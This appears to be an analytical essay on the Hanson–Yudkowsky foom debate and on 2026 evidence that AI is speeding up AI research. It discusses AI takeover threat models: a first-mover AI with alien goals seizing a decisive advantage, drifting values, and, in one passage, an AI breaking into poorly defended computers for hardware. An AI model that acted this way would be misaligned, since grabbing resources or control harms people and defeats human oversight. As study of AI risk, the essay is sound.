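# Do AI risk scenarios with many AIs concede Hanson's case against local foom?

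## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed in 2008

In the last weeks of 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared a blog, argued about how machine intelligence would arrive. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected it to develop across the whole economy. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that one AI would probably improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else within weeks, an event they called "foom". He thought the human future would then depend on that AI's goals.

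People still return to the argument because much later writing on AI risk looks more like Hanson's picture, with steady progress, many companies and many AIs rather than a lone machine in a basement. Whether this amounts to conceding Hanson's case depends on what he denied, and he denied less than many readers suppose.

### The record

After a first exchange in June 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky posted replies to each other on the blog *Overcoming Bias* through November and December, and Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. Hanson opened the November round with a parable about UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keeping the gains to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance and, if nothing would, why anyone should believe the same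 story about a small team of AI minds.

MIRI later published the posts as a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky on how an intelligence explosion might unfold. LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky moved to after the debate, lists one further post by Hanson, from 2014.

The posts are informal and sometimes hurried. Hanson and Yudkowsky each complained that the other had misdescribed him, so it is safer to take each man's position from his own posts. Hanson wrote out Yudkowsky's argument because he was tired of waiting for it, and Yudkowsky answered that this was only one of several routes he had in mind. When Yudkowsky sketched Hanson's view, he warned that the sketch might be a straw man.

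Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, before an audience of its staff. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had done. On Hanson's telling, the first farmers won roughly half of the gains while their neighbours copied them and won the rest, and Edinburgh got some advantage from starting the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. The motion was much weaker than foom, because an AI project could exceed both precedents and still fall far short of ruling everyone. The audience began at 45 for the motion and 40 against, and finished at 32 for and 33 against, with many more people undecided. Hanson counted the result as a win but said it probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

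### Foom, and Hanson's alternative

On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky said he expected a fast, local increase in capability. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Foom" meant an AI far smarter than anything else, able to quickly develop technology that would take people decades, probably including nanotechnology that builds things molecule by molecule. Local foom is therefore a jump in capability, confined to one AI or project, that puts it far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours.

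Recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does the next round, was expected to drive the process. It would eventually lead to superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at nearly every cognitive task. The transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it is called the takeoff. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat better than the last, though the whole transition may still be quick.

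Yudkowsky allowed for a longer timescale than the one in his definition. Ten days later, in a list of his positions, he wrote that a foom lasting two years would still be enough for the argument. Hanson replied that if outsiders could see the AI after one year, they would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. They also disagreed about how much the AI would have to grow. Hanson estimated that going from unimportant to world-conquering in a week meant more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right, and imagined programmers spending some years pushing the AI up to a critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of self-improvement to reach nanotechnology, and more after that.

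The most important word in their dispute is "local". Yudkowsky wrote that most people who disliked his scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

In Yudkowsky's summary, Hanson instead expected a large and varied population of AIs, each good in its own domain, to trade knowledge and skills. The AIs, their human owners and the surrounding economy would improve together in a collective foom that no single agent could produce, and the benefits would reach trading partners and suppliers. In the post where he began to wrap up the debate, Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the knowledge and skill it has accumulated. He asked readers to imagine many AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared content, whose AIs improve mostly by gathering more and better content. Such an industry might grow very quickly, but he found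 it hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of others".

Hanson meant "very quickly" literally. He had studied the few times when growth suddenly sped up, including the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he thought another was about due. He expected the change to take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to month, compared with about every sixteen years in 2008. An economy that doubles monthly is about four thousand times larger after a year. He saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that the historical pattern would not continue. He also thought that whole-brain emulations ("ems"), human brains scanned and run as software, were somewhat more likely to arrive first than hand-coded AI.

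Later summaries tend to leave out these numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, with people improving technologies over decades or centuries. That is a fair account of how he thought innovation works, but it omits how fast he expected the economy to grow. An economist writing at Econlib when the e-book appeared did notice this more dramatic part of Hanson's view. He sided with Hanson against a sudden foom but was surprised that Hanson granted that superintelligence was plausible at all.

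In the post that set the stage for his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed the points on which he thought they agreed. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and some people should already be working out how to make it "friendly", Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals are good for humanity. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. The guess may have been low, since Yudkowsky wrote two weeks later that a local foom was "likely".

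### Five claims inside the argument

Yudkowsky's case for danger runs from a self-improving program to a ruined future, and it needs several things to be true along the way:

1. Feedback: when AI improves AI, each gain makes the next one easier, strongly enough to overcome whatever slows progress down.
2. Insight: a small number of deep ideas about how minds work is enough to set this off.
3. Locality: the gains stay inside the project that makes them.
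4. Dominance: a large enough lead turns into control of the world.
5. Goals: whatever the winning AI wants, it is probably not what people want.

Yudkowsky argued that a process which improves itself will either stall or grow explosively, with only a narrow range of gentler outcomes in between. Hanson replied that economies are full of such feedback loops, and that with rare exceptions they add up to ordinary exponential growth. He concluded that foom would require a loop much stronger than the forces that dampen it.

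Hanson thought the dispute came down to the insight claim, and asked how powerful architecture is and how quickly anyone can find improvements to it. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more big insights, "definitely not one" and probably not a hundred. A team that found several of them first could leap ahead. That would be less likely if progress came in thousands of small pieces, because no single team would hold many of them.

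Locality depends on how much of one project's improvements spills over to its rivals, and how quickly. Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs would struggle to use each other's learned knowledge or code, so an AI's improvements to itself would not spread to others. Hanson expected leaks and shared standards to keep any one project from getting far ahead, as they do in most industries.

Yudkowsky illustrated his case for dominance with a payoff table for a hypothetical AI that has goals unlike ours and has just won a decisive first-mover advantage. The AI gets 10 units of what it values if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over the universe. Yudkowsky expected it to take over. A lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world is called a decisive strategic advantage. An agent that uses one successfully becomes a singleton, a single agent or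 organisation that makes the world's most important decisions unopposed.

The table doesn't show whether any AI will face that choice. Yudkowsky had a separate argument for that, based on three kinds of technological terrain. On smooth terrain, nobody wins everything even if nobody shares. On steep terrain, the leader wins if everyone hoards, but sharing keeps the field together. On terrain with cliffs, someone eventually gets the option of taking over whatever the others do. He classed nanotechnology as steep and AI as having cliffs. Hanson answered that any technology looks winner-take-all once people expect others to treat it that way, and that this expectation can itself start a war. He wrote that Yudkowsky would need "a damn good additional argument" to show that AI was worse than every earlier technology, and that he had not yet seen one. Hanson did allow for something similar with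 ems. If one group made the last breakthrough in modelling the brain when computers were already far cheaper than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth to use as it saw fit.

The remaining dispute was about goals. Yudkowsky's default story was that researchers with shallow understanding build an AI whose values drift as it rewrites itself, until it is clever enough to protect them from further change. He thought good intentions would not help much, and mocked a published proposal to teach an AI to value happiness by training it on pictures of smiling people, saying such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hanson replied indirectly. He expected values to keep changing as they always had, and when Yudkowsky pressed him for an example, he offered ems who are only mildly upset at dying because other recent copies of them survive, which he did not find terrible.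 He thought people are protected by property and law, which AIs would also need to keep the peace among themselves. He therefore half accepted that future minds would not share our goals, but denied that this would make them deadly to us.

The odds Hanson quoted roughly cover the four claims from feedback to dominance. If the claims were independent, someone who gave each a 56% chance would give all four together a 10% chance, and someone who gave each 32% would give them 1%. They are not independent, because strong feedback makes dominance easier, but the arithmetic suggests that two people can give overall odds that differ by a factor of ten without either being unreasonable about any one claim.

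Yudkowsky said that his reasons for expecting foom were alternatives, any one of which might be enough: computers would be doing the research, a modest change in brain design separates humans from chimpanzees, and an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. This is a fair defence of the feedback claim, but it gives less support to locality. These are mostly reasons to expect steep growth, and steep growth everywhere at once would have fit Hanson's view well.

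### Many AIs and no winner

A multipolar scenario is a future in which many AIs or AI-using organisations hold power and none dominates. Such a future contradicts only part of Yudkowsky's case.

Suppose three companies hand most of their AI research to AI, which makes the capability of their systems double every three months. One company is a month ahead, so its AI is about 26% more capable than the others'. This lead could fail to produce a singleton in two ways. Locality is false if the leader's methods reach the other two companies within weeks, through departing staff, published papers or theft. Even if nothing leaks, a 26% edge might be too small to overpower two rivals and the governments behind them, in which case dominance is false.

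Feedback is strong in both versions, and neither gives the AIs better goals. If all three companies train their systems in similar ways, people may face three systems with goals their makers did not intend. The insight claim could fit either version, because ten brilliant ideas that everyone learns within a month would give no company a lead.

The example also shows that Hanson believed people would be reasonably safe among many AIs, because the AIs would keep to a legal order that protected human property too. Someone can agree with him that there would be many AIs but reject his view that the law would protect people.

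### Three ways to concede

People use "concede" for three different acts, and the argument over who won in 2008 suffers when they run together.

On 3 December 2008, in one of the central posts of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky supposed for the sake of argument that a community of diverse AIs could share knowledge, code and insights, and that each would get most of its improvements from outside. "Fine," he wrote. "The humans are not out of the woods." He argued that the AIs would still leave people behind, because biological brains could not take the upgrades. He still thought the scenario was unlikely.

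Changing one's mind is different, because it requires having held a view and given it up. Yudkowsky did this in a small way at Jane Street. He had cited an analysis by Shulman in which whoever can run ems 10% faster soon controls the whole market. He had also mentioned a study that counted against it, in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the weak ones took ten years to go out of business. When Hanson objected that being a little better at one thing seldom lets anyone take over everything, Yudkowsky said that he would concede the point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient."

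A researcher who took up AI risk with several competing companies in mind, and who never defended the AI in the basement, has nothing to retract. Similarly, a scenario with a two-year takeoff concedes nothing Yudkowsky needed, since he had already said that two years would be fast enough. Very fast economic growth from AI wouldn't count against Hanson either, because he had forecast an economy that doubles every month.

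## How AI that improves AI could speed up progress

Feedback is the part of Yudkowsky's case that people can now partly measure, because AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how strong this feedback could become and whether economic history helps predict it.

### Yudkowsky's argument from recursion

The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky's posts of late 2008 tried to explain why this process would differ from the ordinary way one invention helps with the next.

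Yudkowsky described thinking as a stack of layers. Evolution produced the human brain, and people then found better ways to think, such as the scientific method. Those methods yield knowledge, which solves particular problems. Improvements at one layer easily help the layers below it but do little to improve the top layers. A physicist with a supercomputer still has roughly the brain of a hunter-gatherer. Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursion" for giving an AI the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. An AI that solves this problem becomes better at solving it again. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes his definition while arguing against a fast takeoff.

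Yudkowsky expected foom partly because computers would be doing the research. As a toy example, suppose engineers need eighteen months to double the speed of computer chips. Human engineers would need another eighteen months for the next doubling. But if the engineers are programs running on the chips, they now think twice as fast and need only nine months, then four and a half, and so on, completing infinitely many doublings within three years of starting. Real chips would hit physical limits long before that. The engineers are equally skilled in both cases, and the programs speed up only because they run on the chips they improve.

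Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly fewer than one other on average, and grows until something stops it if the average is slightly above one. This comparison underlies his view that self-improvement would either stall or accelerate rapidly.

In his 2013 technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky named the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a project gains each time it uses thinking to produce bigger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more thinking. He looked for evidence in Moore's law, the progress of chess programs and human evolution. Fairly steady selection seems to have turned ape brains into human ones without each step taking far longer than the last, which is some reason to doubt that returns to better brain design fall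 off steeply. But evolution did not use the smarter brains to design better ones, so we can learn little from it about how easily an AI could find improvements to itself. Yudkowsky presented the returns as an open question, and asked people on all sides to write down their return curves and say which ones were already inconsistent with history.

### Hanson's reply from economic history

In posts he exchanged with Yudkowsky in November 2008, Hanson pointed out that people use tools to improve other tools, often in circles where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly, but such bursts usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in all of human history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

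Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson thought it hard to imagine a better candidate for a takeoff driven by tools. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed.

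Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He proposed "recursivity" as a separate factor, meaning how quickly a competitor's output turns into its own resources or changes its structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and he saw no reason why AIs should gain more from their earlier successes than a human team with good tools.

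Hanson based his own forecast on the three big bursts of growth. He estimates that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. If the next change is as large as the industrial one, the world economy will double every three months, and if it is as large as the farming one, every three weeks. His forecast of a doubling every week to month is close to the faster of these two figures. He allowed the next change only a few years because each earlier one was complete in much less time than the old economy took to double.

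This forecast rests on only two ratios, so the evidence for it is thin. Yudkowsky instead objected that hunters, farmers and factory owners all had the same kind of brain, so their growth rates were little evidence about a process that improves the brain itself. Hanson distrusted theories built for a case nobody had yet seen, and preferred ones that people had tested against the past.

In Hanson's forecast, the new economy doubles very fast, but each doubling takes about as long as the one before, whereas the doublings in Yudkowsky's loop keep getting shorter.

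### A model of the loop

A standard model of innovation, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, can produce either shape. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given performance. This quantity has changed a great deal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the fall in the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at about 700-fold by 2026. Let E be research effort. The proportional growth rate of A is then

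$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k\,E^{a}A^{-b}$$

Here k sets the overall pace and a gives the returns to effort. If a is 0.5, quadrupling effort doubles the speed of progress. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

If a fixed number of people do the research, E is constant and growth slows as A rises. The field has avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A raised to the power a − b. Growth accelerates if a is greater than b and slows if a is less than b.

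If a − b = 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If a − b = −0.2, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes twelve months. The last row shows the chip engineers' case, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| a − b | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
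|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 3 weeks | 17 hours | 2 years |

Yudkowsky was right that only a − b = 0 gives steady growth, and that any other value eventually leads to a stall or an explosion. But at a − b = 0.2, the doublings don't take less than a week until about the thirtieth, when the software would be about half a billion times as efficient as at the start. It would probably have hit some other limit before then. So a wider range of outcomes would look gradual to people living through them than the chain reaction analogy suggests.

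Something like foom could also happen because research effort may jump when AI takes over the research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper of September 2026 from a research centre on AI policy, points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, while copies of an automated researcher could add the equivalent of millions. If a is 0.5, a thousandfold rise in effort makes growth about 32 times faster, so a doubling that used to take a year takes under two weeks. This burst doesn't require a to exceed b. If a doesn't exceed b, the burst fades, but it could produce a lot of progress first, provided that the new researchers are useful without a thousand times as many chips for their experiments.

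*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last, because more workers act in parallel and build on shared results. Accelerating progress therefore does not mean that ideas are getting easier to find, so the paper sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, in which each system in a sequence helps to build a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work.

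The equation does not specify how many projects take part. E can be the effort of one secret laboratory, or of fifty companies that read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, with A as the software they have in common. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something that AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can do together, with no single AI rewriting itself. If a exceeds b, Hanson's collective foom and Yudkowsky's local one both accelerate, so the returns to research do not determine which of them happens.

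### Evidence from inside the AI companies

People who ask whether the loop has started often mean different things. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" in *When AI builds itself* only for an AI that designs and develops its successor without human help, and says it hasn't reached that point. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for growth faster than exponential. The loop is certainly running in the loosest sense, so the useful question is how strong it is.

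AI now does a good deal of AI research and development. Alan Chan and his co-authors on the GovAI paper cite Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 AI systems did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. They also cite OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. These are large changes, but AI's share of the work may differ from its share of the progress, because companies presumably hand over the easiest tasks first, and the remaining tasks may be what limits how fast research advances.

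Estimates of how much more each researcher gets done are less direct. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code were as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. People are not very good at judging such gains in their own work, and METR gave reasons to doubt that the gains were so large.

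The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining the company's benchmark results, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

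The main measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

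Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but it said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. There is good evidence that progress at one company sped up and that AI contributed a lot to the speedup. The exact size of the effect is much less certain, and so is whether it extends to messier work without clear answers.

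Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it when capabilities advance twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

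A twofold speed-up does not show that a exceeds b, because any useful tool raises E and makes progress faster for a while. The acceleration continues only if the extra progress produces enough further research. Cunningham and eight other economists tried to estimate whether it does from published figures. They drop the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, and split the loop into three links: how much software progress a given rise in research effort brings, how much that progress adds to AI's capabilities, and how much more research the better AI gets done. If the strengths of the three links multiply to more than one, acceleration sustains itself with no growth in staff or computing power.

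Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about one, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds about four and a half points to the Epoch index. For this feedback to sustain itself, doubling efficiency would have to double research productivity, so each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. A rough estimate of the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, which means that doubling efficiency makes research about one and a half times as productive.

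On these numbers, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be, but Cunningham and colleagues say the numbers are uncertain. The published estimates they list for software progress range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to ten times. If the tenfold figure replaces the threefold one and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the measured 9% is enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would make the returns worse. The gain per point also seems to be rising. Two of the nine wrote in METR's summary of the paper that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

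### Forecasts of what comes next

Some researchers think the chips already in place would be enough for AI to speed up progress. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without new chips or data centres. Tom Davidson, who appears in the podcast, and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that if AI research were fully automated, there would be about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Neither outcome is a foom that takes only weeks, but the second would be close enough to worry anyone who thought Hanson had refuted the idea.

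METR's assessment changed several forecasts within days. The most detailed revision came from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that the use of AI now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. This is about the result of attributing 80% of the measured speed-up to AI. They stress that this is a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the model above, if a is 0.5, effective research effort must almost triple for progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

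Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

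Their methods give dates more than a year apart. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress in research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027, and the date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

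The record of these forecasts is a reason for some caution. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* barely changed the forecast. In November, they judged the acceleration due to AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. The updates have been honest and quick, but the latest relies most on METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3.

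In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who himself expects very rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below one half. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

### What could stall the loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the fullest sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he uses, get a shortfall of less than a factor of two from their own inputs. A gap this large between two careful calculations is not very surprising, because so many of the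 inputs are unknown.

Naam's claim in September that there was no sign of acceleration looks weaker since METR's assessment appeared six weeks later. His argument about resources is harder to dismiss. The field has needed exponentially more people and computing power just to keep its pace, so AI's growing contribution might only offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. This would become clear if spending stopped growing and AI's help only prevented a slowdown. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This supports those who expect the loop to speed up progress, but METR was looking about a year ahead, and Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence.

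Experiments are the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck. AI researchers learn largely by training models and seeing what happens, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on work other than final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting. How bad this is depends on whether cleverer researchers can get by with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data were compatible with either answer, because labour could replace computing power fairly well in one version of their analysis but not in the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

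Small experiments may also mislead researchers. In the Forethought podcast, James Tillman and Davidson discuss ideas whose benefits appear only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Automated researchers who could only run small tests might pass over the next idea of this kind.

The part of the work that AI improves least could also limit progress. Suppose that training a model involves two kinds of computation, each requiring 50 units. If AI cuts the second to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55. If AI eliminates the second, the total is still 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that ends when most of the remaining computation is the kind AI cannot reduce. They expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as making existing models run more efficiently, and less with new model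 designs.

A related doubt concerns research judgement, or "taste", which means knowing which problem to work on and which odd result to follow up. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering that large-scale training needs. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different. Lifland and colleagues treat taste as one more ability that improves with each generation, and in the median run of their full model, AI's taste reaches the level of a typical researcher's by September 2026. If they are right, the bottleneck Lambert still sees should also ease with each generation. Better evidence on taste would do more to settle the disagreement than another measurement of how much code AI writes.

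One objection to recursive self-improvement, raised by Cindy Wu, is that most of the work in AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for a narrow purpose tend to spread, as the transformer did from translation to almost everything else.

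Wu also argued that progress depends on data, which someone has to produce. Patel had paid for a study comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. That fits Wu's view that data matters, but the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating it artificially, and an automated AI researcher could do both. The study covers only public datasets for the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. It doesn't show that a model could learn the work of doctors or lawyers without their help, which is closer to what worried Wu.

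Patel himself imagines AI that is very good at AI research but uneven elsewhere, and that uses its research skill to make its successors good at the rest. In his scenario, it makes as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-6 (2026). That is much slower than a foom of weeks, but well within the two years that Yudkowsky said would be enough.

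## Whether capability comes from a few insights or from knowledge and computing power

A small team can overtake the world only if all it lacks is insights that a few people could have. If it also needs huge numbers of chips and most of what humanity has learned, it has to get them from the wider economy, where its rivals can get them too. This is why Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about how much of a mind's ability comes from its architecture and how much from its content.

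### What the two men expected

In his collected debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more big insights (p. 445). When Hanson objected that foom would take a whole stock of powerful architectural ideas, Yudkowsky replied that one or two might be enough (p. 450).

His evidence came mostly from biology. Chimpanzees do no science, yet they share about 95% of our DNA, and he thought the five million years since the two lineages split were too short for evolution to build much complicated new brain machinery. He added on page 444 that the human genome holds only 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, so the brain's design is unlikely to contain a thousand deep mathematical ideas.

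He also thought that a good design would need little hardware. He suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even a 1996 one (pp. 256–257), but he called this a very rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it". He did see one important use for extra hardware. If an AI was improving itself too slowly, it might break into thousands of poorly defended computers, and the added power could tip it into rapid growth.

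Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is valuable because millions of people do specific things there. A new city in the desert would attract few residents, even with a better street plan. On page 10 he wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones. In his 2011 summary (pages 493 to 498), he wrote that most AI successes came when falling hardware costs let people apply old methods more vigorously. He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

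Hanson instead attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to language and culture, which let our ancestors accumulate knowledge, and he saw no reason to expect many more gains of that kind. He said on page 449 that if someone gave a group of people better brains and left them alone in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them.

Hanson accepted that architecture matters a little, and Yudkowsky gave knowledge some role. On pages 453 and 454, Yudkowsky imagined the first real AI downloading human knowledge from the internet and absorbing it very fast because it had the right design. The fact that today's AI learns from the internet therefore doesn't by itself refute him. He would be wrong if the right ideas turned out to be of little use without enormous amounts of hardware and detailed work.

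### Cyc and brain emulation

Hanson's favourite example of content was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand as logical statements that a computer could reason with. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, a program Yudkowsky admired, and had concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson praised the size and scope of Cyc's knowledge in December 2008. He wrote on page 227 that serious AI projects would want to import that knowledge if Lenat was even roughly right.

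Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed a test in which someone replaces every English word in an AI with a random symbol and sees what the AI can still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc might still be able to count. Hanson replied that the test was bad because a person who heard and spoke only random symbols couldn't hold a conversation either.

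Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a detailed comparison of the two men's forecasts, notes that Cyc had grown to 25 million statements and that the most advanced AI systems needed none of them. By 2011, Hanson acknowledged that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or put it in the wrong format.

But Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against typing knowledge in by hand than against the importance of knowledge. A language model receives words as arbitrary code numbers, so consistently renumbering them before training would make no difference. It learns how words relate from the way people use them in billions of sentences, which requires both those sentences and a learning method that Cyc lacked.

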